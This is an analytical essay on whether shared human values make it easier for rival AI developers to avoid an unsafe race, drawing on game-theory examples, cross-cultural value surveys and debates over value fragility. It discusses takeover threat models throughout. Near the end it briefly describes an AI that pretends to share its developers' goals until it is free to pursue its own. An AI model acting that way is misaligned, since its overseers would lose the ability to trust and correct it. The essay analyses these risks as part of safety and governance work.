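# Whether shared human values make it easier for AI developers to coordinate on safety

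## The argument that shared values help rivals cooperate

Several companies, and some of the governments behind them, are trying to build AI systems that would match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. Many of those involved believe that the first such system will give its owner enormous power, and many believe that it could be disastrous. When the researcher Katja Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction, as Grace reported in Time. The danger is a reason to go slowly, but a developer that does so alone may let somebody else gain the power first. Writers on AI governance have therefore looked for anything that might help rivals hold back together. One candidate is what the rivals share as humans, because the futures they want may resemble each other far more than any of them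 resembles the future that an uncontrolled AI would bring about.

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about equally close to building very powerful AI. Each is a company or a state, and each can raise its chance of finishing first by taking less care, for example by testing its system for a month instead of a year. The race can end in a win for A, in which A finishes first and keeps its AI under control, or in a rival's win, in which B does. It can also end in a catastrophe, in which the first powerful AI pursues goals that its developer did not intend and cannot correct, and takes power or destroys humanity. Both developers lose in a catastrophe, and it hardly matters to either which of them built the AI.

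The argument that shared values help then runs as follows.

1. Human values are closer to each other than to the goals of an uncontrolled AI.
2. So each developer ranks a rival's win far above a catastrophe.
3. Racing makes a catastrophe more likely.
4. So each developer should give up some of its chance of winning in order to lower the risk, and agreements to do so are easier to reach and to keep than in an ordinary arms race.

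Premise 1 compares distances between sets of values, so it could be wrong in two ways. People's values may be further apart than they seem once one person can remake the world, and an uncontrolled AI's values may be closer to human values than most writers assume. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) retells the disagreement as a conversation with friends. Grace suggests that any humans with vast intelligence at hand would have a similar chance of a very good future. The friends reply that the other side might be more foolish, and might permanently lock in a half-considered version of its present values. Premise 1 therefore also depends on what exactly rivals would have to share.

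Premise 2 uses the closeness of rivals' values to rank the possible outcomes. The blogger Scott Alexander gave a vivid version of it in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). An interviewer had asked the founders of OpenAI, then a new AI laboratory, whether open research would empower a "Dr. Evil". Alexander answered that if Dr. Evil ever used a superintelligent AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because anybody at all controlling the first superintelligence is more than humanity has a right to expect. A commenter on the 2026 post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argued more soberly that if the winning team shares many of your values, most of your values will probably still control the future.

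Premise 2 can also hold for reasons that do not depend on premise 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a firm may prefer a competitor's success to a disaster because coming first is not worth so much more than coming second, or because the disaster would threaten the wider economy. Wanting to stay alive is also enough reason to prefer a rival's win to extinction, even for people who do not admire the rival. But premise 2 requires a developer to rank a rival's win far above a catastrophe, since one that ranks it only a little above has little reason to give anything up. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how much enmity rivals feel and how much a given amount of enmity changes their behaviour.

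The reason for premise 3 is that developers can move faster by being careless. Alexander imagined a race between a Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes, and a Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests and so wins any fair race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would shorten the time left for safety research, draw money away from it, and make it harder for the United States and China to work on it together. There is also a little experimental evidence that competition makes people careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and found that those who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. The data did not support their planned comparison between levels of risk, so the experiment gives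 no evidence that people take more care when the danger is greater. Nobody's survival was at stake in the experiment, either. Developers also have to believe premise 3 before they act on it, which raises the question of what happens when rivals share values but disagree about the danger.

Premise 4 makes one claim about what a developer should do alone and another about what several developers can agree on. One claim can hold without the other, since a developer may be willing to slow down only if its rival does. On the second claim, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that rivals have more trouble cooperating when winning is worth much more than losing. Similar values narrow that gap. Whether they narrow it enough depends on which game-theory model fits the developers' situation, how much trust a pause requires, whether restraint can last, and whether rivals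 can acquire a stake in each other's success. What developers and governments have already done is also relevant evidence.

### A small example

Two ideas from economics and game theory make premise 4 precise. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

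Suppose developers A and B can each be careful or hasty. A careful winner always keeps control of its AI, while a hasty winner loses control one time in five, causing a catastrophe. If both take the same care, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one is hasty, it finishes first three times in four. Both score their own win at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. Bitter rivals might score the other's win at 10, and friendly ones might score it at 90.

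| A's choice | B's choice | Chance of catastrophe | A's expected utility, rival's win scored 10 | A's expected utility, rival's win scored 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0% | 55 | 95 |
| Hasty | Careful | 15% | 62.5 | 82.5 |
| Careful | Hasty | 15% | 31 | 79 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 20% | 44 | 76 |

If the bitter rivals are both careful, A can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. If A alone is hasty, it finishes first with probability 0.75 and keeps control in four fifths of those cases, so it wins with probability 0.6. B wins with probability 0.25, and A can expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 62.5. A therefore does better by being hasty, even though this creates a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A also does better by being hasty if B is hasty, since it can then expect 44 rather than 31. B's position is the same, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to be hasty, although both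 would prefer the 55 they could expect if both were careful. Teams can reach this outcome without doing the arithmetic. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) remarks that each team might cut its safety a little in response to the other's cuts, then a little more.

The friendly rivals face the same technology and odds, yet A does better by being careful whatever B does (95 against 82.5, and 79 against 76). Mutual care is the only equilibrium, so in this example shared values are enough to make both rivals careful without a treaty or an inspector.

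The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why moderate closeness may not be enough to prevent a race. If a rival's win scores between 40 and 75, mutual care and mutual haste are both equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. Closeness also helps only if haste is dangerous. If hasty winners always kept control, haste would be the better choice whenever a rival's win scored below 100, so even the friendliest rivals would race.

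Grace explored a more detailed version in a spreadsheet, where each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of its safety work also benefits the other. In one setting, the rival is racing as hard as it can and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory, while an AI built with no attention to safety has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. The best choice in the model is to put everything into safety and give up all hope of finishing first, even though these conditions seem to favor racing. Making the rival's probable victory safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning unsafely oneself. Grace does not put much faith in the model, but it does show that a rival can be worth helping even if it is worse than oneself by one's own values.

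### Where the argument came from

The debate began with a comparison to nuclear weapons. By 2009, several authors had called for regulation to slow the development of machines as capable as people. Others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, sometimes citing failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined how the case of intelligent software differs from the nuclear one. In a 2011 abstract for the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from nuclear treaties, but will find it harder to coordinate.

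They saw more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence has been stable and nuclear powers protect their allies, so one more country with the bomb is a limited threat. AI that can set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design ever better successors, threatens every state once anybody builds it, because it may cause an accidental catastrophe or give its owner military dominance. An AI treaty would be difficult partly because compliance is hard to verify. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, conspicuous equipment, whereas AI research, as they described it, needs only skilled people and computers, which inspectors would have to watch across whole countries. A state that secretly broke the treaty might also become too strong for anyone to punish. And few governments would willingly give up the economic and humanitarian benefits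 that advances in AI bring along the way.

The abstract also described a game-theoretic model in which the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of competitors, the random variation in development times, how much taking extra risk speeds up development, and the "strength of preferences for developing safe AI first". Values enter the model through that last parameter. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues quantified it as "enmity", which is 0 for a team that is indifferent to who builds a safe AI and 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. The bitter rivals in the example have an enmity of 0.9, and the friendly ones 0.1. Lower enmity lowers the risk in their model, and they added that friendlier teams could also consider agreements to leave a dangerous equilibrium. Tomasik (2013) considered the extreme case in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, arguing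 that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in racing.

Shulman later restated the argument as it applies to governments on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that if there is a large risk that AI will overthrow all of them, they all gain from going more slowly, and that spending one to three years on the most dangerous stretch instead of a few months is clearly worthwhile if it averts a 10% risk of disaster. He put great weight on evidence. A convincing demonstration that an AI was planning a takeover would make each government keener to prevent one, and would let it infer that the other, seeing the same facts, had become keener too. This step relies more on shared fear than on shared ideals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that by September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading developer, was calling for "pacing the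 frontier", which means slowing AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up.

### When a rival's win looks like a catastrophe

None of this will persuade someone who thinks a rival's win would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. The philosopher David Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about AI risk, and reported their answer in a 2010 footnote that Tomasik quotes. The consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent the creation of advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it first. On this reasoning, American AI would pose risks to the United States, but far smaller ones than Chinese AI would.

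There are serious grounds for thinking that shared values help rivals cooperate. Shulman and Armstrong thought that an intelligence explosion might let the leading state safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals, and they named permanent totalitarianism as one possible result of a national monopoly. States that don't trust their rivals with that much power would have strong incentives to push ahead. Armstrong and colleagues allowed that enmity could exceed 1 for teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer disaster to a rival's victory, though they left that case out of their model. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) begins from AI's potential to amplify the power of states. The guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* sums up the everyday American version of the argument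 as the claim that China will not slow down and that authoritarian AI must not win, then strongly rejects it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that such reasoning could lead officials who find lagging behind a rival unacceptable to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

A person can hold this view and accept premise 1 in full. Claims that human values are close usually concern the long run, or what people would want after a good deal of thought, but leaders deciding whether to race also have to consider what a victorious rival would do to them next year. In another comment under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a commenter expects most humans in charge of a superintelligence to produce very good futures eventually, but expects the winners' political enemies to fare worst in the short term, and suspects that the long-run similarity may therefore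 not count for leaders. Companies may face a milder version of this problem. Grace wrote in Time that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a lot. A score of 10 for a rival's win need not reflect any deep difference in values, so the decision to race depends more on how the people making it rate a world in which they have lost than on how similar their values are in the abstract.

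Others favour racing because they think the danger is small. An essay from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grants that a reader may consider the risk to humanity so small that permanent Chinese dominance would outweigh it, though its author does not think even this would justify an arms race. Goodwill between the rivals would not change such a reader's mind, for the same reason that the friendly developers in the example race once rushing does no harm.

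It is hard to tell how bad developers think a rival's win would be. The fact that they are racing is weaker evidence than it seems. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get its horse inside before its enemies do, while nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that the cities are doing this does not show that it is in their interest. Shulman and Armstrong observed that nuclear history is not much help either. Manhattan Project scientists asked whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations indicated that this was extremely improbable, so no leader had to weigh a decisive weapon against a serious chance of destroying the world.

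## What it means for rival developers to share values

The fact that developers are racing is weak evidence of how bad they think a rival's win would be, so it makes sense to look at their values instead. People can have similar values in at least three ways. They can have the same motives, such as a desire for status, for safety or for the good of their families. They can want the same things for the world, such as an end to disease, no matter who brings it about. And they can care about each other, so that each wants the other to do well. These often go together, but shared motives alone give a developer no reason to accept a rival's win. For example, Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V both wanted Milan, and they went to war over it in the 1520s.

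Suppose that two founders, Anna and Boris, care only about their own wealth and prestige. They would give identical answers to a questionnaire about their values, but each wants to be the one who wins. If the winner keeps everything, each scores their own win at 100 and the other's at 0, which is no better than a catastrophe. If they also wanted to stay alive, the other's win would score slightly above 0. In the earlier example of careful and hasty developers, both would be hasty. Making their motives more alike wouldn't help, since they are already the same.

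Now suppose that Anna and Boris both want above all to cure cancer, and neither minds who gets the credit. Anna can then score Boris's win close to 100 even if she can't stand him. If their wishes differ, she can still score it that high if they care about each other, because Boris will let her live as she likes even if he thinks she is wasting her time. But before the race is over, she has to believe that he cares about her. Shared wishes require less faith in him as a person, though she still has to believe that he means what he says about cancer.

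Even unselfish motives can set people against each other. PsyPost's *Massive study spanning 42 countries reveals some surprising similarities in human psychology* (2023) describes a questionnaire on basic social motives that includes the item "Caring for family members is important to me". Two parents who strongly agree with it can still come into conflict because they care about different families. Two leaders devoted to their own nations can conflict for the same reason.

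### What surveys of values have found

Most of the cross-cultural evidence concerns what people say matters in their own lives, and they agree on that to a surprising degree. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) draws on data from 63 nations, including representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 school teachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 college students from 54. Respondents rated dozens of values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), and Schwartz and Bardi grouped the values into ten types.

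In all three sets of samples, benevolence ranked first on average. It covers helpfulness, honesty and loyalty, mainly towards people one is close to. Self-direction, which is independence of thought and action, and universalism, which is concern for the welfare of everyone, outsiders included, came next. Power, meaning dominance over people and resources, came last. Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the other samples in its set, where 1 would be a perfect match. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 national samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. The main exceptions were in Africa, where the mean was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Respondents in the black African samples rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. The researchers suggested this may be because people there grow up in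 large households that depend on obedience.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) checked this picture against three datasets that measure values in different ways: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that culture does not determine values in any strong sense. Only conformity varied roughly as it would if each nation had its own value system. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* extends the result from abstract values to the examples people give of them. For most examples, people within a country differed from each other more than countries did. So in these respects, an American developer may differ hardly more from a Chinese rival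 than from an American one.

Newer surveys mostly agree. *People almost universally value having good character, happiness, health, meaning, and relationships* (Lomas, Felton and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding in its title from 22 countries, with some variation in priorities. White and Muthukrishna analysed answers from nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries and found that more educated people tend to hold values closer to Western ones. According to the London School of Economics, Russians with little schooling were culturally very distant from Americans, while Russians with a degree were much closer. AI researchers are highly educated, so those in rival countries may have more in common with each other than their compatriots do, though their governments also answer to the rest of the population.

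National values can be highly correlated and still differ considerably. Schwartz and Bardi found that American students surveyed between 1989 and 1995 rated universalism 1.7 standard deviations below the international norm and achievement 1.7 above it. Teachers in Singapore rated self-direction 1.5 standard deviations below the norm. The values of rich Western countries and the rest of the world also diverged between 1981 and 2022, most sharply over tolerance and self-expression.

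There is less agreement about what the world should be like. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) draws on surveys of 7,443 students and on nationally representative samples with 640,178 people. At least a quarter of respondents valued nature over humans, and about 35% valued humans over nature. Country characteristics explained only 5–7% of the variance in how much moral worth respondents gave to each. This disagreement might hardly matter between neighbours, but it could matter a great deal if one of them were deciding what to do with the planet. Since the disagreement is mostly within countries, a rival's nationality is weak evidence of which the rival values more.

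None of these surveys can settle who should hold power. Schwartz and Bardi asked people what guides their own lives, not whom they would trust to direct a very powerful AI. Someone who cares little about having power may still dread living under someone else's power. Two people who both put benevolence first may each conclude, out of loyalty to those close to them, that only their own government deserves to win. Universalism would do more to reassure a rival, but rivals would need it most in times of conflict, and Schwartz and Bardi suggest that it might threaten a group's solidarity at such times.

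The respondents were also mostly ordinary adults, teachers and students. The heads of AI companies and of states are a tiny and unusual group, and a strong desire for power may have helped some of them get there. Schwartz and Bardi cite studies that link people's stated values to behaviour such as voting, cooperation and choice of occupation, but none of those respondents had unchecked power over everyone else.

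### Whether people are mostly selfish

How a winner would treat the losers depends partly on how much people care about strangers. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued about this with a critic in the comments under a 2024 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether human values would stay close to one another if taken to the extreme. Barnett thinks that people are mostly selfish and that trade and law make them cooperate anyway. He counts concern for family and friends as selfish, but not concern for total strangers. Following Adam Smith, he pointed out that a baker who cared about nobody else's welfare would still sell bread. If people became entirely selfish, he added, charitable donations might fall from 3% of GDP to nothing, but people would presumably go on trading and obeying the law. Even a sociopath would usually find that fraud isn't worthwhile, because the penalties are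 severe and nobody wants to deal with a known cheat.

The critic agreed about the baker but thought Barnett was overlooking that trade depends on most people not stealing, lying or killing even when they are confident of getting away with it. On this view, fraudsters can make a living only because the people around them trust each other. The critic said that perhaps 1% of people treat others purely transactionally and already do a lot of damage, and that a world in which 90% did so would be horrifying.

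Their disagreement comes down to how people behave when nobody can punish them. Barnett admitted that a selfish person has no incentive to tell the truth about things that nobody will ever find out. But he regarded life as a repeated game, in which the truth often comes out and a bad reputation hurts the person who earns it. That fairly describes most business, including business between AI developers today, but it may not describe the world after one of them has won. A developer with a decisive lead might not need trading partners or fear courts, and would then lack the incentives that keep Barnett's baker honest. If the critic is right, some of the winner's decency could survive, since it never depended on punishment. The dispute therefore matters more to the loser of an AI race than to the baker's customers. Even the critic's view offers only limited comfort, because a developer can't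 be sure that its rival's leader is not among the 1%. Another commenter doubted that anybody, themselves included, could safely hold unlimited power.

In *Altruistic, More than Reputational Concerns, Drive Legacy Motives, Values, and Aspirations*, Bae, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) combined answers from 904,516 people in over 100 countries and found that people endorse altruistic motives more than egoistic ones. In one part, 8,313 people, most of them American, gave an average rating of 5.67 to the wish to leave a good impact on the world and 4.95 to the wish to be remembered. The gap was about twice as large among people who had donated an organ to a stranger and among effective altruists who give away much of their income, which suggests that the answers reflect real motives. In another part, with 38,623 people, respondents in 58 of 59 samples cared more about "intrinsic" goals than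 about wealth, fame and image.

This doesn't refute Barnett. The intrinsic goals include personal growth and, in some samples, health, which are hardly altruistic. The values that Bae and colleagues count as altruistic include benevolence, which is largely the concern for family and friends that Barnett calls selfish. Someone could give every answer Bae and colleagues classify as altruistic and still do very little for strangers.

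*Homo cooperans* (Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk, 2026) tests concern beyond friends and family more directly. The experiment paired each of 101,123 people in 125 countries with an anonymous partner and offered a choice between a larger payout for themselves and an option that served a common cause. If both partners cooperated, an additional $400 went to measures against climate change, according to Bernama (2026). On average, 69% cooperated. Because the partners were anonymous, nobody could gain a reputation or face revenge, so Barnett's incentives can't easily explain the result. But it may reflect a shared wish to protect the climate as much as care for the partner. The partners also came from the same country, according to The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026), and cooperating meant giving up some money rather than letting a foreign rival get ahead.

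The participants expected only 47% of others to cooperate, and people were too pessimistic in 124 of the 125 countries. Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026), in *On being better than average in values*, found a similar gap when they asked 993 adults to rate the importance of various values to themselves and to most other people, on a scale from 1 to 6. Power came last in people's own priorities in all three countries, but they thought that others cared about it considerably more:

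| Country | Importance of power to oneself | Importance of power to most others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.99 | 4.07 |
| China | 3.45 | 4.03 |
| Malaysia | 3.30 | 4.19 |

Even the third of respondents who valued power most thought it was at least as important to others. This gap may exist because people are too suspicious of others, or because they flatter themselves and see others more clearly. Either way, two rivals with similar values could each believe that the other is the power-hungry one, and a developer acts on the values it thinks its rival has. Better information may help, since *Homo cooperans* reports that telling participants how willing others were to cooperate made them more cooperative themselves. But convincing a government that its rival means well is much harder than telling somebody the results of an experiment.

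### How much is enough

Anna and Boris might accept each other's success even if they never care about each other. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagined a world in which everyone wants lots of tasty food and nobody minds if others starve. They could all still agree to build an AI that feeds everyone, because each of them needs a share of the results but not control of the AI.

The important factor here is how fast the value of extra wealth falls as a person gets richer. Economists call this decline diminishing returns. A second house, for example, adds less than the first. If powerful AI makes the world vastly richer, someone with steeply diminishing returns could lose the race, receive a small fraction of the wealth and be nearly as content as the winner.

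Suppose the wealth at stake is a million times what one person needs to live on. As before, having all of it scores 100 and a catastrophe scores 0. Bare subsistence also scores 0, to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows how three kinds of people would score a rival's win, depending on how much the rival leaves them.

| Share the rival leaves | Wants as much as possible (twice the wealth is twice as good) | Diminishing returns (each tenfold increase adds the same value) | Content with 0.01% |
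|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 83 | 100 |
| 1% | 1 | 67 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 33 | 100 |
| Bare subsistence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle case, six tenfold increases separate subsistence from owning everything, so each is worth about 16.7 points. A person who expects to have 10% of the wealth if the rival wins is one step short of the top, so they score the rival's win at 83. In the careful-and-hasty example, scores above 75 guaranteed care and scores below 40 guaranteed haste. A person with diminishing returns would therefore be careful if they expected a tenth of the wealth and hasty if they expected a ten-thousandth. A person who wants as much as possible would be hasty in every row.

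That person need not be greedy. Someone with modest personal needs may want the universe to hold as many happy lives as possible, and so think that twice the resources would do twice the good. This idealist loses nothing by coming second to a rival who wants the same thing, but loses nearly everything to a rival who wants something else, even one who offers them a comfortable life. Two idealists with different ideals could therefore be harder to reconcile than Anna and Boris. Diminishing returns also do little to reconcile people who want to be first, since only one developer can be.

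A leader's time horizon also matters. Barnett argued that population growth serves even his selfish interests. New people who don't share his values reduce his share of power, but growth also speeds up innovation and makes him richer in absolute terms. Another commenter replied that over a very long future, one could probably get the same wealth by a slower route and keep a larger share of power. A leader who mostly wants to live well for the next fifty years should side with Barnett and find a rival's win easier to accept, but one who wants to shape the next million years may not.

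All of this assumes that the winner shares. Suppose a developer with diminishing returns expects a tenth of the wealth if the rival is generous and only subsistence if not, and considers the two equally likely. Its score for the rival's win falls from 83 to about 42. If the ungenerous rival would also persecute the losers, which the developer scores at −50, the average falls to about 17 and the developer should race despite its diminishing returns.

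This fear is probably weaker for companies than for states. A company that loses to a competitor under the same government can usually expect its staff and investors to keep their property and rights. A state that loses to a hostile power may have nobody to appeal to, and a promise of great wealth won't reassure it much if the winner could take the wealth back at any time.

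## How far an uncontrolled AI's goals would be from human values

A rival who might take everything back could still be better than an AI that has no use for people. Premise 1 would still hold if people's values differed a good deal, as long as an uncontrolled AI's goals were much further from human values than people's values are from each other. Writers on AI risk have usually assumed that they would be, but some of their reasons apply to people as well, and tests of real AI models have had mixed results.

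### Why the distance could be enormous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent's intelligence and its final goals (what it wants for its own sake) can vary independently, so almost any goal can go with high intelligence. He called this the orthogonality thesis. If it is right, a very intelligent AI would not necessarily work out for itself what is worth wanting. Carlsmith illustrated the thesis in a 2024 lecture with a chess program, which will play better chess as its programmers improve it but will never decide to help the meek. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a false belief leads to failed predictions, but nothing comparable happens to an agent with a bad goal. We might therefore expect aliens to arrive at the same mathematics as us, because they would be responding to the same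 facts, but not necessarily at the same goals.

Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis with some caveats, and Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. This claim about which minds are possible leaves open which goals an AI would get from training on human writing and feedback, so it can't by itself show that an uncontrolled AI's goals would be far from human values.

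Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that an AI with nearly the right goals could be almost as bad as one with arbitrary goals. He expects the future to contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals in detail, along with the standards by which people revise them. In one of his examples, recounted by Carlsmith, an AI whose goals lacked only boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. In others, an AI whose goals left out contact with reality might put everybody into machines that simulate a pleasant life, and one whose goals left out consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. He says we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved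 just these few qualities, so in his view a non-human mind can have values close to ours.

Carlsmith reconstructs the argument that one missing piece would do so much damage using a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it directly. Suppose you and an AI would rank today's mostly familiar options, such as building a hospital or a casino, in much the same order. A superintelligent AI could choose among vastly more arrangements of matter, and the one it ranks highest may lie far outside the range where the two rankings agree. If they don't agree at all there, you should expect the result to be about as good as a random arrangement, and nearly all random arrangements are worthless. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because someone would still have to show when and why the agreement breaks down.

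### Whether people would be as bad for each other

This reasoning isn't specific to AI. It concludes that extreme optimisation will make two sets of goals diverge even if they agree in ordinary cases, and it doesn't specify how different the goals must be at the start. People's goals differ too, so Carlsmith asks whether people might be "paperclippers" to each other. In these debates, paperclips stand for anything worthless from a human point of view that an AI might fill the universe with.

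Carlsmith borrows an image from Scott Alexander, who compared moral systems to train lines around San Francisco. It doesn't matter which line you take from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but in Alexander's caricature, if they took their principles to the limit, the utilitarians would cover the universe with rats on heroin and the believers would spend eternity singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

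Classical and negative utilitarians are a harder test because they are so alike. Carlsmith remarks that they share human bodies and brains, thinking styles and even blogging communities. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. Today, both would gladly pay for better pain relief. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian would prefer it empty, since an empty universe contains no suffering.

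For the classical utilitarian, then, losing to the negative utilitarian would be about as bad as losing to a paperclipper. The negative utilitarian could accept losing to the classical one, because a universe of pure bliss contains no suffering. A universe of paperclips would suit them just as well, provided that nobody suffered while the AI was making it. A negative utilitarian who was sure of this would have no reason to fear an uncontrolled AI more than a rival. So two rivals with similar values may still disagree about which outcome would be a catastrophe, and one may have much more to lose from the other's win.

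The problem gets worse the more fragile one thinks human values are. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into factions over slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure, with each faction finding the others' universe worthless. Some of Carlsmith's friends already think that endlessly repeated bliss, or bliss inside a simulation, would be fine, while Yudkowsky considers such futures worthless. At the extreme, you could trust only your present self, because even reading a book might change your values slightly. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this, but Carlsmith thinks avoiding that conclusion requires some further assumption.

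One such assumption is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". It is a particular problem for people who expect AIs to end up with bad goals because their minds will be messy and reflect in unpredictable ways. Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, gives roughly that explanation, and Carlsmith answers that human minds seem pretty messy too. The surveys of human values don't help much in testing the assumption, since they record what people say now rather than what they would want after long reflection.

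Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, has since partly defended convergence (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Herd expects most people with secure power and an honest AI adviser to become something like libertarian utilitarians, who want others to live well and freely but keep plenty of resources for their own pet projects. In the discussion under *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey*, a commenter called this far too specific and compared it to a Christian being unable to imagine anyone going through eternity without ever trying to worship God. The commenter added that an AI adviser could just as well lead a ruler towards Confucianism or Scientology. Herd admits to being unsure, and convergence has not been established.

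Carlsmith thinks that a great many people, if given control of the universe, would do much better than a paperclip-maximizing AI, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a nice place to live. But he gives no argument for this in the essay, and he is wary of judging people by how much one would like the universe they would create as dictator. Almost nobody does well by that standard, and people have never needed to, because checks and balances have always kept any one person from controlling everything.

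Another reply is that perhaps no single agent will ever optimise the whole universe. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) describes AIs that act like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but don't take over the world for Walmart's sake, because nobody built them to pursue a goal by every possible means. If relentless optimisers are dangerous to their users, companies also have a reason not to build them. Carlsmith is less reassured. He notes that AI might upset the existing balance of power, and that a world of many AIs, each wanting a different kind of office supplies, could still have no place for humans.

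All these replies support premise 1 only if they apply more to people than to AIs. If nobody optimises very hard, a rival's odd values and an AI's slightly wrong goals both do little damage. If people's wants have diminishing returns, they would find it easier to share, but Carlsmith asks whether developers could give AIs such wants too. Premise 1 therefore requires value to be moderately fragile, so that it survives the differences between people but not the kind of mistake that would give an uncontrolled AI its goals.

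### Leaving out the nose

Grace's objection to Yudkowsky suggests that value could be fragile in the way a face is. A face no longer looks human without a nose, but it can survive many smaller changes. Yudkowsky's examples all remove something completely, so they don't show what would happen if an AI cared slightly too little about boredom or valued satisfaction a bit more than joy.

Suppose a good future needs both joy and variety, and you care about them equally. The winner of the race has 100 units of resources to divide between them. You value the result at the square root of the product of joy and variety, so either is worthless without the other. A winner with the same kind of values but different weights will divide the resources in proportion to those weights.

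| Winner's weights on joy and variety | Value to you, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 100% |
| 60% and 40% | 98% |
| 90% and 10% | 60% |
| 99% and 1% | 20% |
| 100% and 0% | 0% |

Premise 1 holds if people differ mainly in how much weight they put on the same things, while an uncontrolled AI might not care about one of them at all. The surveys give some support to the claim about people, since people in different countries rank similar values in a similar order. But the table applies only if you and the winner mean the same thing by joy. If the winner's favourite kind of pleasure is worthless to you, as it is among Carlsmith's factions of utilitarians, it doesn't matter how much weight each of you puts on joy.

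The same calculation shows how an AI could do well. Grace thinks an AI that learns from a lot of data is unlikely to miss something as obvious as the nose on a face, and almost none of the computer-generated faces Grace looked at were badly malformed. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, but Grace guesses that writing values down this way seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now. People also learn many of their values from examples, so an AI's errors might be no larger than the differences between two people. In that case, the AI's values could fall inside the region that human values cover, and its rule would be no worse on average than another person's.

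This makes a small distance plausible for an AI that training has shaped as its developers intended. But Grace allows for an important exception, in which training might produce an AI that understands what its developers want and pretends to want it too, until it is free to do something else. Such an AI would have learned human values just as well as it had learned faces, but only as facts about people, and its own goals could be almost anything.

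### AIs as another kind of people

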